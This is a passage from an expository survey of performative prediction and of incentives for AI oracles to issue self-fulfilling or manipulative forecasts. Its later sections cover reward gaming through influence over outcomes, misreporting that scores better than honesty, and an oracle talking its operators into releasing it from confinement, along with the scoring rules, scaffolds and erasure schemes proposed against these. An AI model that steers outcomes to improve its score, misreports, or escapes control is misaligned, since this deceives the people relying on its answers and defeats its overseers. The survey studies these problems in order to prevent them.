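The simulation also suggests that the theoretical condition is stricter than necessary. With the lender's settings, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem covers only sensitivities (ε) below about 0.027. Of the values Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 qualified. For repeated gradient descent, no value met the condition in their original theorem, yet the method converged when ε was small. The condition is tight for the hardest problem with a given γ and β, but a particular lender may face an easier one.

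The simulation is weak evidence about real lending. Its applicants all know the model's weights and follow a formula that guarantees a smooth reaction. Changing an application also doesn't affect whether the applicant defaults. The experiment therefore shows a lender keeping up with applicants who make their records look better, but it doesn't test the self-fulfilling case, in which the high interest rate itself causes defaults.

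### How good a stable model is

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if the data react weakly. The distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, with θ limited to values that give genuine probabilities, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

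*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model, although the preceding result had made stability look like a reasonable substitute for optimality. In a simple version of their example, the operator chooses θ between −1 and 1, people respond with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Both γ and β are 1, so the convergence condition holds. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round and approaches the unique stable model, 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. The distance bound doesn't rule this out, because it allows a gap of 1.5 and no model is more than 1 away from the stable one.

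This loss equals (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2. The first part is ordinary prediction error, which is zero for the stable model. The second part rewards the operator for pushing z away from zero, regardless of what she predicted. Retraining doesn't account for that reward because each round treats z as fixed. A Brier score for a yes-or-no event has a similar second part, q(1 − q), which is why the coin's stable and optimal models differ even though the loss seems to measure only accuracy.

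Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether those ideas are reasonable elsewhere. They argue for minimizing the performative risk directly, which requires the operator to learn how people would react to models she has not yet deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts that operators usually want low performative risk in the end, but notes that a stable model is easier to certify and can be found by ordinary retraining alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an operator can test stability on the data she has, but those data generally do not show how any other model would perform once deployed.

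### The two-action decision as a retraining problem

The decision maker from the previous section, who chooses between two actions based on an expert's forecasts, fits this framework. Let θ be the pair of forecasts for actions 0 and 1, whose true probabilities of success are 0.5 and 0.25. He takes the action with the higher forecast. A data point records which action he took and whether it succeeded, and the loss is the squared error of the forecast for that action.

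The honest pair (0.5, 0.25) leads the decision maker to take action 0. That action succeeds half the time, as forecast, so no other pair fits the resulting data better and the honest pair is performatively stable. The misreport (0.2, 0.25) leads him to take action 1, which succeeds a quarter of the time, again as forecast, so the misreport is stable too. It is also performatively optimal because action 1 is easier to predict, which is why the misreport also paid the expert more. The false figure for action 0 doesn't increase the loss, which depends only on the forecast for the action he takes.

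The convergence theorem, which would have ruled out two stable models, does not apply here. Moving from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.24, 0.25) changes the decision and so replaces all the data. An arbitrarily small step across the tie would do the same, so no finite sensitivity ε is large enough. Strong convexity also fails, because the loss does not depend on the forecast for the untaken action. As a result, there are infinitely many stable pairs: any pair with 0.5 for action 0 and a lower value for action 1, and any pair with 0.25 for action 1 and a lower value for action 0.

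The result of retraining depends on the initial forecasts. Suppose each round corrects the forecast for the action taken and leaves the other unchanged. From (0.4, 0.45), the decision maker tries action 1, lowers that action's forecast to 0.25, switches to action 0 and arrives at the honest pair. From (0.1, 0.3), he tries action 1, lowers its forecast to 0.25 and never switches. An overestimate leads him to try the action and correct the forecast, but an underestimate can keep him from trying it. In the second case nobody has lied, but he still takes the worse action because of a false forecast, as he did on the dishonest expert's advice.

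Both literatures describe forecasts that the resulting data cannot contradict, and in both the misreport earns the better score. Othman and Sandholm treated this as a defect in the payment and designed a different scoring rule to remove it. Performative prediction defines the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss, so the misreport is optimal. That definition suits an operator who wants only small prediction errors, but not one who wants the action to succeed, because the loss does not measure success.

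The misreport in the decision problem is right about everything that happens, so neither an audit nor retraining removes it. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, stability here guarantees observational correctness but not counterfactual correctness. In the biased coin example, by contrast, the optimal model is visibly wrong about the flips it influences, and retraining corrects it.

### Accurate forecasts without continuity

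Jumps are common outside decision markets. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the forecast determines whether a student gets help, so it can change the outcome a lot. With such a cutoff, as in the epidemic example, there may be no stable model. In a similar case from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

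Perdomo's 2025 paper nevertheless proves that a forecaster can always predict such events accurately, in a certain sense, and efficiently. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not people's features. Outcomes may react to forecasts in any way, even discontinuously, and the forecaster need not know how in advance.

For each new case and each possible forecast p, the forecaster adds up her past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts near p. A positive total means that she has been forecasting too low in such cases, and a negative total means too high. If the total is still positive at p = 1, she announces 1. If it is already negative at p = 0, she announces 0. Otherwise she finds a p at which the total is zero and announces that. Such a p exists because she has chosen weights that vary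 continuously with p, so the total cannot change sign without passing through zero. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had used the same argument, but they needed the public's reaction to be continuous, whereas Perdomo needs only the forecaster's weights to be.

After n cases, the forecaster has n forecasting rules, one from each round. For every later case she picks one at random. This randomized rule is *multicalibrated*, meaning its errors average nearly zero both overall and under each test in a chosen list. A test might count only older students or give more weight to high forecasts. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the best possible rate even when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Perdomo also shows that for yes-or-no outcomes and a suitable list of tests, the randomized rule is performatively stable under squared loss.

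Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the stability result to cases where people also change their features. They proved that an operator gets a stable mixture by choosing at random among the successive models of any *no-regret* algorithm. Such an algorithm's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Under squared loss, a version of ordinary retraining is no-regret, provided the operator fits each model to all the data so far and not just to the latest batch. In the example where retraining failed, an operator who starts at 0 and always announces the average of past outcomes then announces 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and settles around one half, with the event happening about half the time.

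These results are compatible with the older conclusion that there may be no correct forecast when the reaction jumps. No individual forecast in the example is self-consistent, because the event is certain not to happen when the operator announces exactly one half and certain to happen when she announces slightly less. The forecasts are right only on average. A test that treated forecasts of exactly one half separately from those just below it would expose the error, but Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The theorem also needs many comparable cases and a reaction that stays the same across them. A school district roughly meets both conditions, but a newspaper that publishes one forecast about one bank does not.

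Perdomo's second result is that this kind of accuracy may not be worth having. Suppose the probability of an event is always 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most one half, and 0.01 lower otherwise. A forecaster who randomly announces either one half or slightly more satisfies every continuous test almost perfectly. But her expected squared loss is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce here, because her forecasts make the event about 50% likely. She could have cut the loss to 0.01 by announcing 0 or 1. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them, and that researchers should think harder about which loss to minimize. Squared loss doesn't determine which way to steer in this example, because announcing 0 makes the event 1% likely, announcing 1 makes it 99% likely, and both forecasts have the same loss.

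## Which answers a score for accuracy rewards in an oracle

Each time an operator retrains a model on new data, she treats people's behaviour as fixed. An oracle that was trained to score well for accuracy, and could predict how readers would react to each possible answer, might instead choose an answer partly for its effects. AI safety researchers worry about this because such a system would be steering events, which building an oracle was meant to avoid.

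The oracle could misreport, giving an answer that readers' reactions will make false, because that answer scores better than any true one. If several answers would each come true, it could also pick one for reasons unrelated to what its readers want. An oracle that never misreported would still have this choice, so the two problems need separate remedies.

### From a short story to a question about incentives

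In 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story, on an online forum for AI-safety research. In it, people at a company building a prediction machine begin to suspect that the machine will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, since these would keep its errors low.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike made the suspicion more technical in 2020, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A system that recommends news articles, for example, can predict its users' clicks better by learning their tastes, by changing their tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The score rewards all three, but a system doesn't necessarily exploit everything its score rewards. In toy environments, Krueger and his co-authors found that this depended on the training method. Adding an outer layer of learning, which kept the versions that had performed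 best over time, could lead a system to exploit its influence on its own data.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) extended the worry to language models. It treated them as predictors of text and counted self-fulfilling predictions among the dangers of asking them about the future. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson co-wrote both this paper and the one by Oesterheld and colleagues from the same year, which contains the most complete mathematical treatment of the incentive. For most of the Oesterheld paper, the expert (a person or an AI system) reports whatever maximizes its expected score. The results therefore show what the score rewards, but not whether a given training method would produce a system that pursues the reward.

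### Why the best-scoring answer is usually false

In the biased coin example, a false forecast scored best because it made the coin more predictable. Small exaggerations gain a lot relative to their penalty, because the Brier score squares the error. If an oracle rewarded by Brier score announces 76% instead of the self-consistent 75%, the error worsens its score by only 0.00006, while the added predictability improves it by about 0.001.

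Larger exaggerations cost more, and the best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the outcome's probability changes per unit change in the forecast. For the coin this gives the optimal forecast of 83.3% from before. If people react against forecasts, the slope is negative and the best report errs in the other direction. The oracle then understates how likely a probable event is, because a more confident forecast would make the event less certain.

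According to the formula, a self-consistent report can be best only if it is exactly one half or if the reaction function happens to be flat at that point. Other scoring rules replace ½ with another number, or have no such point at all. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a theorem by drawing smooth reaction functions at random. Under mild conditions on the randomness, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best. (Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are an exception, since an oracle that can make an event certain by announcing it gets a perfect score.)

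They also prove that every strictly proper rule can have this problem, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence and only one forecast is self-consistent. Imagine first a world in which every forecast comes true. An oracle that announces p there earns G(p), the honest forecaster's expected score. Because G is strictly convex, for any p* between 0 and 1, some other forecast earns more. Now suppose that the world pulls outcomes very slightly towards p*. Only p* is then self-consistent, but the scores have hardly changed, so the other forecast still earns more.

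### How large the error can be

An oracle that is almost never exactly honest could still be honest enough to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that result from it:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f × L_G / γ.

- L_f is the most that the resulting probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast, and so measures the oracle's influence.
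- L_G is the steepest slope of G. The steeper G is, the more the oracle gains by moving the outcome's probability.
- γ is the least curvature of G. The more sharply G curves, the faster the penalty for a false report grows.

For a single probability under the Brier score, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the error is at most half of L_f. If changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the outcome's probability by at most 0.2 points, the oracle's report can therefore be off by up to 10 points. For the logarithmic rule, a version of the bound that compares slope and curvature at each forecast separately gives a smaller limit of about 0.22 × L_f, or 4.5 points in this case. If L_f is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the oracle's report differs from it by at most the bound divided by 1 − L_f. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a similar limit on the distance between stable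 and optimal models. Their general setting has no counterpart to the bound on inaccuracy, because a model's parameters usually aren't probabilities that can be compared with outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues then computed the best-scoring forecasts for simple reaction functions. With two outcomes and a straight-line reaction, the worst error equaled the bound for slopes up to 0.5, under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. For steeper slopes the worst error shrank, partly because a more influential forecast is also more self-fulfilling.

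A forecast can therefore have a small error and a large influence. Suppose that 50% is the only self-consistent forecast, and that raising the announcement by one point raises the event's probability by 0.8 points. An oracle rewarded by Brier score can get its best expected score by announcing 100%, which makes the probability 90%. Its expected score is then −0.10, compared with −0.25 for the honest answer of 50%. Announcing 0% would also give an expected score of −0.10. A check of the oracle's record after it announced 100% would show an error of 10 points, but the announcement would have moved the event's probability by 40.

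For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions, in which the resulting probabilities were weighted averages of five randomly drawn distributions, with the forecast supplying the weights. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes and analysed the remaining 948. Under the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score, the results were:

| Straight-line distance | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
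|---|---|---|---|---|
| From forecast to resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From forecast to self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An oracle that wrongly shifts about seven percentage points from one outcome to another makes an error of 0.1 on this measure. The bound was usually far above the actual error, by 0.40 on average. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly outcomes responded to the forecast (0.31). Substantial misreports don't require a specially constructed example, but randomly drawn reactions provide little evidence about how often a real oracle's readers would react so strongly.

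### Can a better scoring rule keep the oracle honest?

With two outcomes, the designer can in principle make the error as small as she likes. The error depends on the slope of G divided by its curvature, and she can choose a G that makes this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves such as G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. The slope of this curve is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K times as large, so the best report is off by at most L_f/K, which shrinks as K grows.

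But the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. To keep the error below one percentage point when L_f is 0.5, the designer needs K = 50. The penalty for a given misreport is then about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. No employer would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and an AI system trained on such a score might learn to predict well in one range and badly in the other. A different formula won't help much, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the stakes vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

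When there are three or more outcomes, even impractical rules can't make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of this surface get the same score. The proof constructs a reaction in which shifting the announcement along a contour moves the actual probabilities uphill, where the oracle scores higher. An exponential rule makes the surface curve sharply in the uphill direction, but some contour has to go around the middle of the triangle, and part of it will be too straight for the rule to penalize misreports along it heavily.

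No scoring rule can guarantee near-perfect honesty against every possible reaction, but the proof shows an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 × L_f when L_f is small. A rule could therefore still do much better than the Brier score did in the simulations.

### Auditing the forecaster

A designer could also punish misreports directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already studied two reactions to forecasts of a yes-or-no event, and combined the score with audits. In the *drift* model, the event's probability moves from p, its value before the announcement, part of the way towards the forecast, as when predictions of inflation make people buy early, which raises prices. In the *reversion* model, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The further the expert's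 forecast is from p, the more likely an audit is to catch her, and she loses c if caught.

Chan proved that under both models, no symmetric strictly proper rule makes reporting p the best choice unless p is 0, ½ or 1, however large the penalty. A penalty can still make the misreport small. For example, if an event's probability starts at 70% and drifts a fifth of the way towards the forecast, and the chance of being caught equals the square of the misreport, then under the quadratic rule the expert does best by announcing 76.7% without audits, 72.5% if c is 1 and 70.4% if c is 10.

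Chan's complete remedy is to stop rewarding accuracy. If the expert receives a fixed salary and can lose money only through an audit, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting p. But the auditor has to judge how far the forecast is from p, and someone who knew p that well would have little need for the expert. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

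The remedy also depends on what counts as an honest forecast. Chan asks the expert to report the probability as it was before she spoke. In the drift model that forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still right after she announces it, but in the reversion model it usually isn't. If a candidate had a 90% chance of winning and the expert says so, the chance falls to about 64%. The only self-consistent forecast is about 78%, and the salary with audits would penalize her for giving it. Self-consistency is the more useful standard for someone who has to act on the forecast.

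### Choosing among answers that would come true

Even a perfectly honest oracle may have a choice to make. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a run on the bank were all self-consistent. Adding the two extreme announcements shows what the quadratic score rewards:

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
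| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Of the self-consistent answers, the score favours 10% and 90% equally over 60%, without regard to the effect on the bank. If the oracle may also misreport, it scores best by announcing 100%, which nearly guarantees a run. The logarithmic rule penalises misreporting more heavily, which lowers the best announcement to about 97%. The resulting probability of a run is still about 94%, so the change of rule makes almost no difference to the depositors.

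The oracle prefers extremes because G is convex. A self-consistent forecast p scores G(p), and a convex curve is never highest in the middle. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, a self-consistent forecast never scores highest if it is a weighted average of other self-consistent forecasts. Symmetric rules such as the Brier score favour whichever answer makes events most predictable. Other rules favour a particular outcome. The exponential rule above, which makes reports nearly honest, would lead the oracle to announce roughly 90%, because its G rises with p. The mirror-image rule, whose G falls as p rises, would lead it to announce roughly 10%.

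A designer who knows that a bank run is bad could therefore score the oracle by the mirror-image rule. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule similarly favoured success. But the designer must then decide in advance which outcome the oracle should favour. For an oracle that answers questions on every subject, she would have to decide this for each question, and would in effect be giving the oracle goals of its own.

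A self-consistent answer can also do harm. A forecast of 90% is honest but helps to ruin the bank. Even if only one answer is self-consistent, it may describe a disaster that it helps to cause. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that their standard of honesty isn't all that matters, especially for an oracle with superhuman abilities, and they call their view of safety simplistic. They also leave open whether an oracle would try to increase its influence, which would raise L_f and loosen every bound in their paper.

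They suggest in reply that people could ask an honest oracle only questions that have a single, desirable self-consistent answer. That would avoid the choice, but someone other than the oracle would have to know enough about f to recognise such questions.

### Training without a reward for influence

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing what the oracle optimizes, so that it adjusts its forecast to match the outcome's probability but treats that probability as given, as if someone else controlled it. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses a forecast p to match a distribution q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium only when p = q = f(p), so it can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, which are also the performatively stable ones. Retraining, no-regret learning, and a prediction market in which each trader has little effect on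 the price all work this way.

These methods make the forecast honest without rewarding the oracle for picking a predictable future. The starting forecast then determines which self-consistent forecast the oracle reaches. In the bank example, an oracle that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probability will end up at 10% if it starts at 59%, and at 90% if it starts at 61%. This is safer than searching for the most predictable future, since nothing pushes the process towards a particular result, but the bank's fate would depend on an arbitrary starting value.

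The reply also depends on the oracle continuing to treat the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained only to predict historical data might never learn to account for its own influence. The experiments by Krueger and his co-authors are a reason for caution, because in them an additional layer of learning was enough to bring out an incentive that ordinary training had not brought out.

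### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig objects to the oracle choosing its answer, but not to its influence. In his preprint, he proposes that the designers fix a rule in advance that determines which set of probabilities the oracle reports. He rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because somebody will read it.

A natural requirement is that the event's probability should lie in the set once people have heard it. Heitzig shows that this is too weak to determine an answer. In his startup example, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the requirement but share no member, so there is no smallest set that meets it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives no information about the event.

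His stronger requirement allows for what readers do with a set. Someone who hears "between 10% and 30%" may settle on "about 15%" and act on that, and the answer gives her no reason not to. Heitzig calls a set C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here f(C′) is the event's probability when readers settle on C′, which can be any subset of C. C must contain all the probabilities that can result, and no others. One subset is the empty set, which stands for the oracle giving no answer, so C always contains the event's probability in that case.

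The smallest such set can be built from below. The oracle starts with the probability that would result if it said nothing. It then adds every probability that would result if readers settled on some part of the set so far, and repeats this step. Enlarging the set can add possible reactions but never removes any. For operations with this property, a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. (The repeated step may need infinitely many rounds to reach that set, and Heitzig gives versions that round the answer outwards and finish in a limited number.)

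Unlike the 1954 proofs, this one doesn't require people's reactions to vary smoothly with the forecast. In the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, where no single forecast could be right, the oracle would answer with the set {0, 1}. This means that many infections are either impossible or certain, depending on which answer the authorities settle on. The answer is correct but doesn't help the authorities much.

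The method gives a more informative answer in the bank example. Suppose a run has a 30% probability if the newspaper prints no forecast, and the reaction to a range of forecasts always falls within the range of reactions to the individual figures in it. If the oracle may report only intervals, Heitzig's theorem gives the answer "10% to 30%". Here 30% is the probability without a forecast, and 10% is the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from 30%. If the probability without a forecast were 70%, the answer would be "70% to 90%".

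Heitzig also describes an even-handed version, which returns the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains every self-consistent single forecast. The two versions can differ a lot. In a numerical form of the startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no forecast. The smallest strongly self-consistent set consists of the probabilities from 10% to about 26% and a few scattered values up to 40%, so it leaves out the self-consistent forecasts of 80% and 90%. The even-handed answer is everything from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the versions a real modelling decision. The designers make it once, for all questions, so the oracle does not choose among answers.

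The even-handed answer may be too wide to act on. The smaller one depends on what would happen without a forecast, and can change abruptly. If the bank's risk without a forecast were 59%, the interval would be 10% to 59%, but at 61% it would be 61% to 90%. Heitzig defends such jumps on the grounds that people's successive reactions really do lead to different outcomes on either side.

A harder objection is that a neutral rule gives harmless answers no priority over harmful ones. An oracle that announced 61% to 90% might well start a run, when it could have announced 10% and been just as accurate. Heitzig gives up the preference for good self-consistent answers that Oesterheld and colleagues wanted, because a system that can select good outcomes can also select outcomes it favours. Which side is right depends mainly on how far people can trust the person or system making the selection.

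### The Scientist AI proposals

Researchers at LawZero, an organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want to keep the selection but move it out of the predicting system. Their aim is a system that understands the world without preferring one outcome to another. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains this aim in non-technical terms, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument.

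Their design has two main parts. The *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of evidence. Its training is *consequence-invariant*, which means that the effects of using its predictions never influence how the developers adjust it or which version they keep. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. The *Scaffold* is ordinary program code that controls which predictions are released. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely certain harms would be if the answer were released. It withholds the answer if that probability is too far above what it would be without the release.

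Heitzig explains that the Predictor in this design handles self-fulfilling answers by treating a published answer as something an outside party has set. It can then make one definite prediction of what would follow each possible answer. For the bank, it would predict a 10% risk of a run if the newspaper prints 10%, and a 90% risk if the newspaper prints 90%. The Predictor therefore doesn't have to find a fixed point. The Scaffold chooses among the self-consistent answers, and it has to follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. One suggested criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would select 10%.

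This design is the most direct reply to the objection that an honest answer can do damage, because it treats harm explicitly and separately from accuracy. It works well for the bank, where almost everyone agrees on what the harm is. The founder who asks about her startup is a harder case, since it may be unclear whether encouraging or discouraging her investors does more harm. Heitzig offers his set as a criterion that requires no such judgement, although he notes that the Scaffold releases a single answer and his rule produces a set.

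Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the check on its answers, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors would do this, and that consequence-invariant training doesn't favour those that would. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. The design also requires a process that converts ordinary text into statements about who claimed what, so that the Predictor treats a claim as evidence and not as fact. Bengio and colleagues specify what this process must achieve but not how to build it.

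Both the Scaffold and Heitzig's rule depend on predictions of what would happen after answers the oracle doesn't give, but only the answer it gives has an outcome to learn from. If the newspaper prints 10%, we see what follows a forecast of 10%, but we don't learn whether 90% would have caused a run. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions.

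## Removing the incentive with random decisions, hidden answers and conditional forecasts

People can learn what follows an answer or decision they would normally avoid by occasionally trying it at random. In 2011 Chen and colleagues based a payment scheme for decision markets on this idea. If every action remains possible whatever the expert reports, the decision maker may test any of the expert's forecasts.

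### Why random tests alone are not enough

In the two-action example, with success probabilities of 0.5 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1, suppose the decision maker still pays the Brier score but now takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 1 − δ, and the other with probability δ. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.25 for action 0 and −0.1875 for action 1, so an honest expert expects

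(1 − δ) × (−0.25) + δ × (−0.1875) = −0.25 + 0.0625δ.

She originally lied by reporting 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1. The false figure now lowers her score whenever he tries action 0, and she no longer gains from this lie once δ reaches about 0.29.

But she can do better by splitting the error between the two forecasts. Her best lie is to report 0.25 + 0.25δ for action 1 and a hair less for action 0. The forecast for action 1 is then too high by 0.25δ and the forecast for action 0 too low by 0.25(1 − δ). On average these errors cost her

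(1 − δ) × (0.25δ)² + δ × (0.25(1 − δ))² = 0.0625δ(1 − δ).

Her expected score is therefore

(1 − δ) × (−0.1875) + δ × (−0.25) − 0.0625δ(1 − δ) = −0.1875 − 0.125δ + 0.0625δ².

This is higher than the honest score when 1 − 3δ + δ² is positive, which means δ is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. To make honesty score better through random decisions alone, the decision maker would have to take the worse action nearly four times in ten, which would lower his chance of success from 50% to about 40%.

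### Dividing by the probability of the action

Chen and colleagues also have the decision maker divide the score by the probability with which he took the action, a step now usually called inverse-probability weighting. If he had a 10% chance of taking action 1 and takes it, he pays ten times the usual score.

Let d(a) be the probability of action a, and let S(a) be the score that the expert expects for her forecast about a if he takes it. Her expected payment is the sum over all actions of

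d(a) × S(a)/d(a) = S(a).

The probability that a forecast is tested cancels because the score is divided by that same probability. The expert therefore expects the same payment as if the decision maker could take every action at once and pay her a separate proper score for each. Each score depends on only one of her forecasts, and she expects it to be highest when that forecast is honest. Her report can still change what he does, but that influence no longer affects her expected payment.

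In the two-action example, if she reports p₀ and p₁, her expected payment is

−0.4375 − (p₀ − 0.5)² − (p₁ − 0.25)².

Since δ has dropped out, no lie pays at any δ above zero. With δ = 0.1, the expected payments are:

| Report for actions 0 and 1 | Plain Brier score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | −0.244 | −0.438 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 (the original lie) | −0.203 | −0.528 |
| just under 0.275, and 0.275 (the best lie under plain scoring) | −0.199 | −0.489 |

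Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark it receives by that chance, so that a student's expected total is the same as if every question had been marked.

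Unlike the asymmetric scoring rule, the method also works with many traders. The organiser divides a trader's score, and the score of the forecast she replaced, by the same probability. In the hiring example, an honest trader earned nothing for raising developer A's figure from 60% to 70%, because the manager hired B. With weighting, she expects to earn 0.01 for this correction, whichever developer the manager favours. If she also lowers B's figure from 80% to 69%, she expects to lose 0.0121 on that change, which is more than she gains on A.

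The decision maker does not have to announce his rule in advance. Chen and colleagues note that he can look at the final forecasts, choose any nonzero probabilities for the possible actions, and then weight the scores accordingly, as long as traders believe that he will do this.

### Why every action needs a chance

A decision rule has *full support* if it gives every action a nonzero probability after every possible forecast. Without full support the cancellation fails, because the decision maker cannot divide by a probability of zero. No other formula would help, because an action that has no chance of being taken produces no outcome to check the forecast against. This is why the impossibility result that Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 holds.

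Chen and colleagues also describe every scheme under which honesty is strictly best and the expected score doesn't depend on the decision maker's probabilities. Each comes from a strictly convex function of the whole set of forecasts, much as ordinary proper scores come from a convex curve. Every such scheme has to weight the part of the payment that depends on what happened, dividing it by the probability of the action.

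A narrow exception applies when the decision maker acts on a single expert's report. The decision maker can then rule out an action after certain reports and still make honesty strictly best for the expert. But arbitrarily close to any such report, there is another after which the decision maker must give every action a positive probability. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception has any practical use.

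### What random decisions cost

The most obvious drawback is that the decision maker sometimes takes an action he believes to be worse. He can keep the loss small. In the two-action example, his chance of success falls by 0.25δ, which is a quarter of a percentage point when δ = 0.01.

But a smaller δ means larger payments when the rare action comes up. Suppose the manager gives developer A a 1% chance of being hired after the trader has raised the forecast that A will finish on time from 60% to 70%. Ninety-nine times in a hundred he hires B and she receives nothing. If he hires A, she gains 7 if A finishes on time and loses 13 if A does not. Her expected profit is still 0.01, but she needs enough money to cover a possible loss 1,300 times that size. The theory assumes that traders are risk-neutral, but a trader who dislikes risk might well keep her information to herself.

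The organiser also takes a risk. Chen and colleagues show that if a decision rule can bring the probability of some action arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the organiser may have to pay. They suggest starting from a budget. For each action, the organiser divides the most he might owe before weighting by the budget, which gives the lowest probability he can afford for that action. He gives the remaining probability to the action he prefers. In the hiring example, he might owe 0.07 points before weighting for the correction to A's figure. If one point is worth a dollar, a budget of $7 lets him reduce A's chance to 1%, but a budget of $1 only lets him reduce it to 7%. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, he cannot afford to run the market.

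The third problem is that the manager must commit to hiring the developer he thinks is slower whenever the draw requires it, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect him to ignore the draw whenever it picks A, they will think A has no chance of being hired and will have no reason to be honest about A. An organisation that already assigns options at random, such as a website testing two designs, could easily keep this commitment. A manager making one expensive appointment would find it much harder, yet he would most want expert advice for that kind of decision.

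Even a committed manager can be sure only that honesty maximises a trader's expected payment for her current forecast. The final prices may not combine everything the traders know. Chen and colleagues argue that they do, under the standard assumptions for prediction markets, if traders can't learn anything about one action from what they know about the others. It is an open question whether they do when traders can, as when two developers would face the same difficult project.

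### Hiding the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also use rare random episodes to provide the incentive, but in their episodes nobody reads the forecast. They assume a worst case in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read its answer and never rewarded it, it would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to give a useful answer.

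Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when an *erasure event* occurs. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read the answer. With some small probability, the answer is hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer and pays the reward. If F is the quantity that people asked about and o is the answer, the reward is

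R = I_E × S(F, o),

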